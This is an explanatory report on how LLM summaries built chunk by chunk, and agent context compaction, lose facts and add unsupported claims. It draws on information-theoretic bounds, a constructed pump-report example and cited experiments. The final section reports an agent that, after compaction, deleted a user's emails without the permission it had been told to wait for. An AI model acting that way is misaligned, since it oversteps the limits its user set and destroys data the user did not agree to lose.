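# Information loss and hallucination in LLM summaries built chunk by chunk

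## How a summary is built one chunk at a time

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call. When a document is longer than that limit, or too expensive to process whole, people often have the model summarize it in chunks. After each chunk, the model rewrites a single summary of everything up to that point.

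Rewriting the summary after each chunk keeps every model call short, but each rewrite can introduce errors. The model can drop exact details, such as a part number or a price, or add statements that the document does not support. A reader who has only the finished summary usually won't notice either kind of error.

### The update procedure

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard form of this procedure for summarising whole books. Let D be the document and B the budget, the maximum length of the summary in words or tokens.

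1. Cut D into consecutive chunks c₁ to cₙ that do not overlap. Each chunk ends at a sentence boundary and leaves room in the context window for the instructions and a summary.
2. Give the model c₁ with the *summarise* prompt. The output is S₁.
3. For every later chunk cₜ, give the model Sₜ₋₁ and cₜ with the *update* prompt. The output is Sₜ.
4. If Sₜ is longer than B, give it back to the model with the *compress* prompt, and let the shorter version take its place before going on to the next chunk.

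Sₜ is the running summary after chunk t, and Sₙ is the summary of the whole document. An update step rewrites Sₜ₋₁ using chunk cₜ to produce an Sₜ that fits the budget. Each update step has the same number as the chunk it reads, so update 3 turns S₂ and c₃ into S₃.

In the update prompt, Chang and colleagues tell the model to add any new vital information from the current chunk and to make the summary read as though it had been written in one go. A final prompt tells it to remove leftover phrases such as "in the current segment". These instructions remove any sign of which chunk a statement came from. The compress prompt contains the summary, a word limit and an instruction to remove insignificant details, but no part of the document, so the model has to decide what is insignificant without the original text to check against.

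Chang and colleagues use a separate compress prompt because, in their experience, models keep adding to a running summary and seldom take anything out, even when the update prompt gives a target length. LangChain, a widely used software library for building LLM applications, has a guide to the same loop with only two prompts, *How to summarize text through iterative refinement*. The user asks for a concise summary of the first piece and then for a refinement after each later one, and nothing enforces a length. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) puts a hard limit on every version of the summary. In its main experiment on scientific papers, each chunk and each summary is limited to 500 tokens, and the model reads up to 25 chunks, so the final summary has to condense up to about 12,500 tokens into 500.

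The books that Chang and colleagues collected average 190,000 tokens. Most of their experiments used chunks of 2,048 tokens. At that size, a book of average length has 93 chunks and needs 92 updates, not counting compressions, to produce a summary of at most 900 tokens.

A model may write a summary much shorter than its budget allows. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise accumulated documents and conversations in a single call. As the input grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the average summary grew only threefold, from 981 to 3,015 tokens. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one barely changed the length. These results suggest that a larger budget will not by itself produce a fuller summary, though the models were small and mid-sized, and the test varied the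 wording of the request, not a hard limit.

In hierarchical merging, the main alternative to a running summary, the model summarises every chunk separately, then merges neighbouring summaries level by level until one remains. Chang and colleagues adapted it from a 2021 method by Wu and colleagues, and it is still in use. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) describes an academic search tool that summarises chunk by chunk and then runs a synthesis pass when a user's saved sources exceed the context window. The chunk summaries do not depend on one another, so a program can produce them all at the same time, whereas each update of a running summary has to wait for the previous one. The disadvantage is that the model summarises a late chapter without knowing what happened earlier, although Chang and colleagues reduce this problem by supplying preceding summaries during the merges.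 Merging also involves far fewer rewrites. A fact from the opening chunk of a 93-chunk book can be lost in any of 92 updates of a running summary, but in only a few rounds of merging.

### Where running summaries are in use

Chunk-by-chunk summarising is used on documents and also inside AI agents, which are programs that call an LLM repeatedly and carry out the actions it requests, such as editing a file or running a test. An agent's history of messages and results grows with every action. When the history nears the limit, the agent has the model summarise it, discards the original from the model's input and continues from the summary. This process is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) examines how popular coding agents do it, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor. In all of these, each compaction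 after the first builds on the previous summary. In the notation above, Sₜ₋₁ is the old summary and cₜ is whatever has accumulated since.

Compacting an agent's history closely resembles summarising a document in chunks, but the timing differs. Someone summarising a document fixes the chunk size in advance, while an agent usually compacts when its history crosses a threshold. Some agents first try simpler measures, such as shortening long tool outputs. Compaction also cuts the number of tokens drastically, by 90 to 99 percent according to Cim and colleagues.

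AI companies now include compaction in their services. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* points developers to instructions for compacting a conversation that already begins with a summary, and for writing their own prompt when the default summary omits something a later turn needs. The service described in OpenAI's *Compaction* returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, so nobody can check what it kept. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, supports compaction in Inspect, its software for testing AI models, through both summaries and the model providers' own services.

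Context windows have grown so large that summarizing in chunks might seem unnecessary. Anthropic's current models accept a million tokens, according to its *Context windows*. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) estimate that *War and Peace* is roughly 753,000 tokens long. Most reports and books would therefore fit whole.

One reason to go on summarising is cost. Belcak and colleagues measured three large open-weight models on rented hardware and found that generating a token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. They also found that leading models lose little or no accuracy on long tasks when they compact their context often. That second finding applies only partly to document summaries, because the agents in these tests could go back to the source files for anything the summary lacked, and a reader who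 has only the summary can't.

Long inputs also make models less reliable, which developers call context rot. Anthropic warns that more context is not automatically better. The evidence varies by task. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models were close to perfect at finding a fact in 512,000 tokens of text. They did much worse at tracking something that changes, such as a code file under repeated edits, and at learning a pattern from many observations. On such tasks, the scores of selected models fell by up to 80 percent as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. None of the tasks was summarisation, but a model faces a similar problem when it summarises a report that revises its figures halfway through.

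A conversation or an agent's log keeps growing, so a model must either update the old summary or summarise everything again each time. Tirmazi and colleagues calculated that summarising an 800,000-token history afresh into 100,000 tokens with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes for every query.

### Omissions, unsupported statements and how to count them

An *omission* is a fact in the document that is missing from the summary. An *unsupported statement*, or hallucination, is a statement in the summary that the document does not entail, even if the statement happens to be true. A text *entails* a claim if it establishes that the claim is true.

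Counting requires units. Evaluators therefore split text into *atomic claims*, statements small enough to judge true or false on their own. "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost four million pounds" contains two, and a summary can get one right and the other wrong. Two ratios follow:

- *Recall* is the number of chosen facts from the document that the summary entails, divided by the number of facts chosen.
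- *Precision* is the number of atomic claims in the summary that the document entails, divided by the number of atomic claims in the summary.

Recall is defined over a chosen set of facts because any summary leaves out most of its source. Recall over every fact in a book would be tiny even for an excellent summary. Someone has to choose which facts should survive, and the score depends on that choice. A common way to test for a single fact is a *probe question*, a question about the document that a person or a model must answer from the summary alone.

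A summary can be accurate and still leave out much of its source. Jeong and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash keep a running summary of scientific papers with ordinary prompting. An LLM judge found that the papers supported 98 percent of the claims in the final summaries. But a model answering multiple-choice questions from those summaries chose "insufficient information" 68 percent of the time, so the summaries apparently lacked most of what the questions required.

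Chang and colleagues also count "omissions", but they mean gaps that make a summary hard to follow, such as a character who appears without an introduction. A summary with none of these gaps can still leave out many important facts.

### A constructed example

The following example is constructed. D is a short field-test report on two industrial pumps, in four chunks, and the budget is 40 words.

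| Step | Text of the chunk | Running summary after the step | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test of pump HX-4520B, rated at 38.5 litres a minute, began on 3 March. | A field test of the HX-4520B pump, rated at 38.5 litres a minute, began on 3 March. | 17 |
| 2 | The comparison pump, HX-4250B, delivers 41.2 litres a minute. It leaked after 212 hours. | A field test of the HX-4520B pump (38.5 litres a minute) began on 3 March. A comparison pump, the HX-4250B (41.2 litres a minute), leaked after 212 hours. | 28 |
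| 3 | The HX-4520B ran 1,400 hours without a leak. The temperature reached 47 °C. Technicians replaced the filter twice. | Two HX-series pumps were field-tested from March. One leaked after about 200 hours; the other ran 1,400 hours without a leak, even in extreme heat and meets safety standards. | 29 |
| 4 | We recommend the HX-4520B, at €3,150 per unit, on condition that the operator changes the filter every 500 hours. | Two HX-series pumps were field-tested from March. One leaked after about 200 hours; the other ran 1,400 hours without a leak, even in extreme heat and meets safety standards. The report recommends it at €3,150 per unit. | 37 |

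No details are lost up to S₂. Update 3 then introduces two errors, in separate calls. In the first call, the model uses the update prompt to produce a 48-word draft: "A field test of the HX-4520B pump (38.5 litres a minute) began on 3 March. It ran 1,400 hours without a leak, even at 47 °C, and meets safety standards; it needed two filter replacements. A comparison pump, the HX-4250B (41.2 litres a minute), leaked after 212 hours." The draft keeps all the details but adds a claim about safety standards that has no basis in any chunk. The claim sounds plausible for a pump that has run 1,400 hours without a leak.

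The draft is eight words over the 40-word budget, so the model compresses it, working only from the draft. It drops both model numbers, the flow rates and the filter replacements. It shortens the start date to "March" and changes 212 hours to "about 200" and 47 °C to "extreme heat", which a strict judge might also call unsupported. It keeps the safety claim. The result is only 29 words long, so both model numbers would have fit easily.

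The name HX-4520B occurs again in chunk 4, so the model could restore it at update 4, but it leaves the name out. HX-4250B does not occur in chunk 4 and is permanently lost. S₃ no longer records which pump leaked, so S₃ and chunk 4 together do not establish that the HX-4520B is the pump that ran for 1,400 hours. The "it" in the last sentence of S₄ therefore rests on a guess, which happens to be right. The model copies the price exactly but leaves out the condition attached to the recommendation, the 500-hour filter change. The recommendation in S₄ is therefore unconditional, and the filter change has never appeared in any version of the summary.

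## Why repeated rewriting loses information

In the pump example, the LLM dropped both model numbers at update 3, one chunk before the report recommended one of the pumps by name. Nothing in the first three chunks indicated that the recommendation was coming. An LLM that updates a running summary always has to choose what to keep before it has read the rest of the document or seen the reader's questions.

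*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) calls this the write-before-query barrier. The paper studies AI agents that remember past conversations, but the same problem arises when summarising documents. A person who summarises a contract for a colleague usually knows whether the colleague cares about the price or the termination clause, but a model told only to write a concise summary does not know which details its reader needs.

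*KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that no summariser can avoid losing some information. Because a summary is shorter than its source, some different sources must end up with the same summary. Suppose two test reports differ only in the flow rate, 38.5 litres a minute in one and 35.8 in the other, and the model summarises both as "Technicians tested a pump." Anyone who has only that sentence must give the same flow rate for both reports, and so must be wrong about at least one. A higher length limit lets the model distinguish more documents, but never all of them. This proves only that some question will be answered wrongly, and a summariser can still work well if the details it omits are ones that nobody asks about.

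### Why a lost fact stays lost

Because each update starts from only the previous summary and the new chunk, the model cannot turn back to chunk 1 to check a figure. Information theory gives this restriction an exact form. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, in bits or in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Let Z be a fact stated in chunk k and nowhere else. For a summary that a model keeps rewriting, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ConCise*, derive:

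I(Z; Sₜ) ≤ I(Z; Sₜ₋₁) ≤ … ≤ I(Z; Sₖ)

This is a case of the data processing inequality, the rule that processing a text cannot add information about its source. After chunk k, the model can learn about Z only through Sₖ. If Sₖ contains "38.5 litres a minute", later summaries may keep the figure, round it or drop it, but once a summary contains only "about 40 litres", no later rewrite can recover 38.5 except by a lucky guess.

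Yan and colleagues assume that the same fact does not come up again. Strictly, the inequality needs a slightly stronger condition, that later chunks add nothing about Z beyond what the summary already holds. Repetition breaks this condition, as when chunk 4 of the pump report names the HX-4520B again. Inference can break it too. If the summary still gives the cost of one of two parts and a later chunk gives the total, the model can subtract to find the other cost. A paper's main finding usually appears again in the conclusion, where the model can pick it up if the summary has lost it, but a part number in a table often appears only once.

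The inequality means that rewriting cannot add information about the source, but it allows the information to stay the same, as when a model copies a sentence unchanged. Yan and colleagues' claim that early facts decay with every rewrite therefore goes further than their mathematics. How quickly information is lost depends on the model.

Yan and colleagues contrast rewriting with notes that a model adds to but never rewrites. Each note stays word for word in every later version, so its content isn't lost, but the notes keep growing and mistakes stay too. In one of their examples, a system had to work out which of two film directors died earlier. It wrote in its first note that it could not tell, repeated this in the next two, and gave the wrong answer. The version that kept the full history answered correctly. Their experiments compare such notes with keeping everything, over at most four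 rounds. They did not test a rewritten summary, so the claim that rewriting does worse rests only on argument.

### How much a summary can hold

A summary's length limits how much information it can carry, even if the summariser is perfect. Let K be the maximum length of the summary in tokens and |V| the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. There are at most 2|V|ᴷ texts of K tokens or fewer, from which Jeong and colleagues conclude that a summary can carry at most K log|V| + log 2 of information. If the document contains more than this about the questions that matter, the summary must lose at least the difference. Once K is large enough for the summary to hold everything relevant, the smallest possible loss is zero.

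With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits, so 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,800 bits. A random seven-digit number takes about 23 bits, so 500 tokens can hold just under 380 such numbers. A readable summary holds far fewer, because most sequences of tokens are not English and a number is useless without words to explain it.

In practice, models seem to keep much less information than a summary's length allows. In Jeong and colleagues' multiple-choice test on scientific papers, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost a third of a point, and "insufficient information" scored zero. With a limit of 500 tokens, summaries from ordinary prompting scored 31.3 percent. After training for the task, the same underlying model scored 66.4 percent at that limit, so much of the loss under ordinary prompting came from what the model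 put in the summaries. Raising the limit to 2,000 tokens also helped, bringing the score for prompted summaries to 64.3 percent.

Tirmazi and colleagues instead ask how large a budget a given set of questions needs. They prove that it equals the one-way communication complexity of a problem in which Alice has the document and Bob has a question. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing his question, and Bob must answer from it. The shortest message that lets Bob answer within a given error rate is also the smallest sufficient summary.

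One of the paper's examples is an agent that records which software packages a project uses. Later, a user asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. That list could name any package, so the summary has to identify the project's packages exactly. Identifying N packages out of U possible ones takes at least about N log₂(U/N) bits. For 200 packages out of a million, this is roughly 2,460 bits, so however the summary is worded, it needs at least about 140 tokens, even if every token carries the full 17.6 bits.

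Tirmazi and colleagues also tested a real system, Anthropic's compaction service. They gave it 15,000 items and told it that its output would be used only to check whether a given item was among them. The error rate was close to that of random guessing and much worse than that of a Bloom filter (a standard data structure for such checks) of the same size. A control experiment showed that the compaction had caused the errors. Specifying the type of question in advance therefore did not prevent these errors. However, exact membership of a huge list is an unusually hard test for prose, and few readers would ask such questions of a book summary.

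### What the missing information can cost

Losing information matters only if someone needs it. Jeong and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two. Let Hₜ be everything the model has read up to chunk t, and let Y be the answers to the questions that matter. The *information loss*, I(Y; Hₜ | Sₜ), is what the full text would still tell someone about Y after they had read the summary. In this report's notation, the theorem is:

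E|V\*(Hₜ) − V\*(Sₜ)| ≤ (√2 · R_max / (1 − γ)²) · √(supₖ I(Y; Hₖ | Sₖ))

V\*(Hₜ) is the highest total reward a reader could expect with the full text, and V\*(Sₜ) is the highest with only the summary. E means an average, and "sup" means the largest loss at any step. R_max is the largest reward or penalty at any one step, and γ is a number from 0 up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The proof compares the probabilities that a reader would give to the possible answers with only the summary and with the full text. The reward lost in one step is at most 2R_max times the distance between these two sets of probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds that distance using the square root of a quantity whose average is the information loss. Adding up the effects over later steps produces the factor 1/(1 − γ)².

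The theorem assumes that the summariser doesn't see Y and that the reader acts on only the summary and, at most, the latest text. Both conditions are easy to satisfy. The theorem also assumes that rewards, and whatever text comes next, depend on the earlier text only through Y. Real documents break this assumption, because the fourth section of a paper builds on more of the third than the answers to a few quiz questions. Jeong and colleagues cover such cases with a weaker version of the theorem that adds an error term.

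The bound is also loose. For a single question at the end, γ can be 0, and a loss of 0.02 nats can lower the total reward by at most a fifth of R_max. But with γ = 0.9, the value used in the paper's training runs, the factor in front of the square root is about 141 R_max. Two total rewards can't differ by more than 20 R_max in that case, so the bound is informative only when the loss is below 0.02 nats, about 0.03 bits. The theorem gives a sound reason to train a summariser to lose less information. But because it sets only an upper limit, it cannot predict how badly a reader will do, and a large loss may lower the reward only slightly.

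### Why the best summary at each step can still fail

Jeong and colleagues split the loss after update t into what that update drops from its own inputs and what was already missing from them. Under the same assumptions, if no single update loses more than ε, the total after t updates is at most t · ε, so 25 updates can lose up to 25 times as much as one. The total can also be zero if the budget is large enough to hold everything relevant at every step, so loss in a running summary is not mathematically inevitable.

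Jeong and colleagues show how writing the best possible summary at each step can go wrong. A hypothetical example illustrates why. Suppose a summary has room for ten details, and a document has five chunks, each with two details that readers will ask about and twenty that they won't. All ten useful details would fit in the summary.

After chunk 1, a summary with room for ten details looks ideal if it holds two useful details and eight useless ones, because it has the information to answer every question that chunk 1 can answer and wastes no space. But it is already full at update 2, so the model must either leave out the new details or delete old ones. If the model can't tell which old details are useless, it may delete one that a reader will need. A model that planned for all five chunks would have kept only the two useful details and left eight places free.

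This strategy could work if the model recognised the useless details at update 2, since deleting them would lose nothing. To test it, Jeong and colleagues generated eight candidate summaries at each update, picked the one with the best immediate score and trained a model to imitate those choices. The trained model scored 29.1 percent on the paper questions, no better than the 31.3 percent from plain prompting. Training that gave each update credit for its later effects produced the 66.4 percent. Planning ahead may not explain the whole gap, because this second kind of training also used trial and error instead of imitating chosen examples.

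### How small losses add up

There is no general formula for how errors grow over repeated rewrites, and Tirmazi and colleagues list this as an open problem. They analyse a single compaction, which they note is the most favourable case because each later one works on the output of an earlier one.

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a fact enters the summary as soon as the LLM reads it, and then survives each later update with probability p. In a document of n chunks, a fact from chunk k goes through n − k updates, so it reaches the final summary with probability pⁿ⁻ᵏ. With p = 0.95 and 25 chunks, a fact from the first chunk survives with probability 0.95²⁴, or about 29 percent, while a fact from the last chunk always survives because no updates follow it. If every chunk contains equally many facts, about 58 percent of the document's facts survive on average.

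| Chunks | First fact, p = 0.95 | Average, p = 0.95 | First fact, p = 0.99 | Average, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 74% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| 25 | 29% | 58% | 79% | 89% |
| 93 | 0.9% | 21% | 40% | 65% |

The last row is for 93 chunks, the length of an average book in the experiments by Chang and colleagues. For a fact from the first chunk of such a book to have an even chance of surviving, p would have to be about 99.2 percent. These figures count each update as one rewrite, but an update that also needs a compress call gives the model two chances to drop the fact.

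Larger chunks help the first fact only if p doesn't fall too far. In the table, with p at 95 percent, cutting the same document into 7 pieces instead of 25 raises the first fact's chance of surviving from 29 to 74 percent. But each update then has to fit about three and a half times as much new text into the same budget, which probably lowers p. If p fell to 81 percent, the whole advantage for the first fact would disappear.

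Another weakness of the model is that it gives every fact the same chance of surviving an update. Suppose instead that half of the facts, such as the subject of the report, always survive, while the other half survive each update with probability 0.90. The average survival rate at the first update is still 95 percent. After 24 updates, however, about 54 percent of the facts from the first chunk remain, compared with 29 percent if every fact had a 95 percent chance of surviving each update. The loss slows because the remaining facts are increasingly the durable ones. A loss rate measured over a few updates can therefore overstate the loss over a long run.

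### One brand name in a running summary

The model also assumes that a fact faces the same risk at every update. Zhu and colleagues published a trace from their benchmark, AgingBench, that lets us examine this assumption. The source text is a series of 50 conversations between a user and an assistant rather than a document. The procedure is otherwise the same, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna makes one update after each conversation, or session.

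In session 4, the user mentioned being loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence, and never brought it up again. In this case, the prompt specified what to keep, telling the model to preserve everything about the user's preferred stores and brands verbatim.

The budget was 2 percent of the words in the conversations so far, which let the summary grow. If a new version was more than 10 percent over budget, the model rewrote it once more. If that version was still too long, the program cut off the end.

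| After session | Length in words | VelvetEssence in the summary? | Answer to a question about the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 340 | Yes, at word 136 | VelvetEssence |
| 20 | 893 | Yes | VelvetEssence |
| 30 | 1,255 | Yes, at word 1,164 | VelvetEssence |
| 35 | 1,470 | No | Not specified |
| 45 | 1,776 | No | PrismAura, a different brand |
| 50 | 1,943 | No | No information |

The line about the brand survived about 25 rewrites almost word for word. Over those rewrites, it moved from 40 percent to 93 percent of the way through the summary, as the text before it grew from about 135 words to more than 1,160 and the text after it shrank from about 200 words to 91. In sessions 31 to 35, every rewrite was still too long on the second attempt, so the program cut between 159 and 630 words from the end each time, and the brand was gone by session 35.

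Zhu and colleagues don't identify which rewrite lost the line, but the cuts are the likely cause. Cutting the last 159 words would remove a line 91 words from the end, unless the model had already moved it up. The final summary was longer than any earlier one in the table, but its only remaining line on skincare was about the user's niece.

A constant survival rate describes this history poorly. The risk of losing the fact looks close to zero for 25 updates and then very high, and it depended on the line's position in the summary and how the program enforced the budget. One trace can't show how common this pattern is. Even with a constant p = 0.95, a fact would last through 25 updates 28 percent of the time. This cause also applies only to programs that cut off the end of the summary, whereas a compress call can drop a detail from any part.

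Many facts can also disappear at once. In another run on the same conversations, the older model gpt-4o-mini kept a notebook of separate notes, which it edited after each session. A single update after session 24 deleted 86 notes, including the one on VelvetEssence, and left five. If each fact survived or disappeared independently, such a large loss would almost never happen in one update.

### Facts that never reach the summary

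VelvetEssence entered the summary and was lost later, whereas the 500-hour filter change in the pump example never entered it. To include both kinds of loss in the survival model, let w be the probability that a fact enters the summary when the model reads its chunk. The fact's chance of being in the final summary is then w · pⁿ⁻ᵏ. A final recall of 29 percent for the first of 25 chunks could mean that the model wrote down every fact and lost 5 percent of them at each update, or that it wrote down 29 percent of them and never lost one. Fewer updates would help only in the first case.

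Zhu and colleagues distinguish facts lost in writing from facts lost in rewriting by checking the memory after session 8 and again after session 50. The conversations state all the test facts in the first eight sessions, so a fact missing at the first check counts as lost in writing, and one that disappears by the second counts as lost in rewriting. They found that systems that extract separate facts lose most of them in writing, while summaries that a model rewrites within a budget keep losing facts as the history grows. This method slightly overstates the losses in writing, since a fact from the first session has already been through several rewrites by session 8.

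Comparing recall for early and late chunks in the final summary can hide information loss. Losses in rewriting lower recall for the early chunks, because their facts go through more rewrites. But a summary that is already full may have no room for new facts, which lowers recall for the late chunks. The two effects can cancel out, so recall looks even across the document while the model loses facts in both ways. Checking each fact right after the update that reads its chunk, and again at the end, distinguishes the two effects.

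## Which details disappear, and how many

The closest measurement of loss in long documents is the reading test that Jeong and colleagues ran on scientific papers. On that test, 500-token summaries that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote with ordinary prompting scored 31.3 percent. The significance of that score depends on the test's design, because multiple-choice questions can let a summary with very little information score well.

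### Scientific papers in 25 chunks

The test set has 338 papers from nine fields, all newer than the model's training data. The papers average 24.6 chunks of about 500 tokens each, excluding abstracts, references and appendices. The model is instructed to summarise the information most important for understanding and reasoning about the paper, without being shown the test questions. A separate copy of the model, given only the final summary, then answers five multiple-choice questions.

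Gemini 3.0 Flash wrote the questions from the full text, with instructions to make each one require information from more than one section. In the first version, the answering model picked the right option 67.5 percent of the time without any summary, partly because right and wrong options differed in length. After Jeong and colleagues evened out the options, this fell to 27.6 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

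The option to answer "insufficient information" matters even more. Accuracy with 100-token summaries was 88.3 percent without this option, because a model that knows a paper's topic can rule out implausible answers, and 7 percent with it.

| Budget in tokens | Compression | Score | "Insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125-fold | 7.0% | 92.1% |
| 300 | 41-fold | 22.4% | 76.8% |
| 500 | 25-fold | 31.3% | 68.1% |
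| 800 | 15-fold | 38.9% | 60.3% |
| 1,200 | 10-fold | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| 2,000 | 6.5-fold | 64.3% | 34.7% |

The compression column divides the average length of a paper by the average length of the final summary. Under the scoring rule, a score of 31.3 percent with 68.1 percent abstentions means the model answered about 31.4 percent of the questions correctly and fewer than 0.5 percent wrongly. The score therefore almost entirely reflects what the summary left out. Even at 2,000 tokens, the summary lacked answers to more than a third of the questions.

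Jeong and colleagues also ran a harder version on 332 papers, asking only about technical details from chunks 3 to 7, such as the reasons for a design choice. After reading those chunks, the model rewrote the summary another 13 to 22 times. The 500-token summaries scored 17.35 percent, down from 31.3 percent. This drop does not isolate the effect of the extra rewrites, because the type of question also changed. The reason for a design choice may appear only once in a paper, whereas the points needed to answer a question that draws on several sections are often repeated.

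Many facts never entered the summary. Jeong and colleagues split each chunk into atomic claims and used Gemini 3.0 Flash to check how many of them the summary entailed right after the summarizing model had read that chunk. The summary entailed 49.8 percent of claims from chunks 1 to 5, 31.7 percent from chunks 6 to 10, 19.5 percent from chunks 11 to 15, and between 15 and 16 percent from chunk 16 on. These figures estimate w, the probability that a fact enters the summary when the model reads its chunk, and show that w can fall by two thirds within one document. Jeong and colleagues think the model avoids overwriting what it has already written. The true intake of new facts is probably lower than these figures, since a claim also counts if the summary already contained it from an earlier chunk.

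By the end, the average summary of a text of about 12,000 tokens contained 33 claims that the paper supported. Precision was 98 percent, so nearly everything in the summary was right.

### Two thousand drug measurements

Those questions were designed to test reasoning across a paper, not recall of a single figure or code. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested recall of exact figures, using invented laboratory measurements such as compound DRG-0042 binding to target TGT-017 with an affinity of 47.3 nM. They had Anthropic's Claude compress 2,000 of these facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000 in one step, a 36.7-fold reduction, and then asked it for 20 of the values. Claude gave eight correctly and answered that it did not have the other twelve, which Zahn and Chana report as a 60 percent loss.

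That figure is unreliable. With only 20 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the loss runs from about 39 to 78 percent. The summary also had no room for 40 percent of the facts. Eight hundred facts in 3,000 characters would have to take less than four characters each, and the code DRG-0042 alone takes eight. The true loss must have been much larger, and the same paper's test of four models points that way. It gives the following shares of correct answers after a single compression:

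| Compression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 2-fold | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 5-fold | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 10-fold | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 20-fold | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first row shows that the models could find the values in the full text, so the compression caused the losses. The individual cells are noisy, though. GPT-5.4 scored higher at five-fold compression than at two-fold, which can hardly reflect a real improvement.

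At high compression, most of this loss was close to unavoidable. The 2,000 facts average about 55 characters, and a bare list entry such as "DRG-0042 TGT-017 BA 47.3" takes about 25 with its line break. A list in that format could hold every fact at two-fold compression, about 44 percent at five-fold and 11 percent at twenty-fold. If the facts in the four-model test were equally long, Claude Opus kept about as many at five-fold compression as such a list could. The two-fold results are better evidence of how models summarise, because a list would have lost nothing at that level. Three of the four models lost at least three quarters of the facts there, even though Zahn and Chana instruct their summarisers to preserve facts as far as space permits.

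As an alternative to summarising, Zahn and Chana propose a database that stores each fact under a key made from its subject and relation. It returned the right value every time in these tests. The test data, thousands of unrelated figures with unique keys, is ideal for such a database and about the worst possible for prose. An ordinary report contains explanation and repetition that a model can cut first, so these percentages should not be applied to ordinary reports.

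### Project decisions over three rounds

Zahn and Chana also tested repeated compression on a conversation instead of a document. They scattered 20 project decisions through 88 turns, totalling 23,000 characters, and stated each decision once. Every decision departed from a common default. For example, the project used Python 3.11 instead of 3.12, allowed seven retries instead of three, and avoided the Redis database because the client had vetoed it. The model summarised the conversation, the simulated project continued, and the model then summarised again from its own summary.

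| Round | Total compression | Decisions kept | Kept, as a share of the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% | 74% |

These are averages over five runs, so they are more reliable than the drug result. They still don't separate the effects of rewriting and length, because compression also increased with every round. A single 31-fold compression might have lost just as much.

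Together, the two experiments show that the compression ratio is a poor predictor of how many details a summary keeps. At nine-fold compression the model kept 91 percent of the decisions, while at ten-fold no model kept more than 15 percent of the drug measurements. A ninth of 23,000 characters is about 2,500, which is ample space for 20 short decisions. The number of facts that must fit in the summary matters more, so a summary of a contract full of figures will lose more details than a summary of a memoir of the same length.

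### Names and numbers after 50 sessions

Three rounds are few compared with the 92 updates that a book can need. Zhu and colleagues tested many more rounds, also on conversations. The VelvetEssence trace comes from one of their 18 histories, which are about 122,000 tokens each and cover six settings, such as research notes, household planning and software development. All the test facts occur in the first eight sessions. After session 50, a program searched the memory for the exact name or number from each of eight facts per history. By then, the model had rewritten the summary at least 42 times since the fact appeared, and the summary was limited to 2 percent of the original word count.

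| Model | Facts missing, whole summary rewritten after every session | Facts missing, latest session kept word for word and older ones summarised |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 88% | 88% |
| gpt-6-luna | 56% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (12 histories) | 22% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60% | 88% |

The loss varies by a factor of four between models, and newer models do not always lose fewer facts. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost nearly three times as many as Haiku 4.5 when it rewrote the whole summary. Results also varied widely between histories, with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points for the two OpenAI models in the middle column.

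If rewriting had caused all of these losses at a steady rate over a typical 45 updates, the middle column would imply a survival probability p of about 95.4 to 99.4 percent per update. That is roughly the range in the survival table above. But a steady rate fits these summaries poorly, as the VelvetEssence trace showed, and part of the loss comes from cutting off the ends of overlong summaries.

The prompt told the model to preserve every name, number, amount and date verbatim, along with every item of any list the user kept, so vague instructions don't explain the low survival rates. A 2 percent budget may make the prompt impossible to follow, in which case the model has to choose which details to keep.

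Reading difficulties do not explain the result either, at least for the stronger models. After session 50, gpt-6-luna correctly answered 94 percent of the questions about these facts when it had the whole history in its context window, but only 2 percent when it had the summaries used for the right-hand column.

Searching for the exact name is a lenient test, because a summary can include a name but omit its connection to other facts. One user said that their budget app, PennyTrack, worked with ZephyrBank. Much later, the user said that Alex's finance tracker, CoinWatch, worked with StarlingBank. The final 1,769-word summary by gpt-6-luna included PennyTrack without its bank, and CoinWatch with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's budget app worked with, the model incorrectly answered StarlingBank.

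### Instructions that still apply

A condition is easy to lose because a summary reads well without it. In the pump report, the recommendation looked complete without the 500-hour filter change. The best evidence on such losses comes from AI agents and concerns users' instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study what they call side constraints, instructions that limit how an agent may carry out a task without changing the task itself.

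In one experiment, a user asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent obeyed in all 100 sessions until its history passed 100,000 tokens and was compacted. When the user then sent a neutral message such as "continue", the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions.

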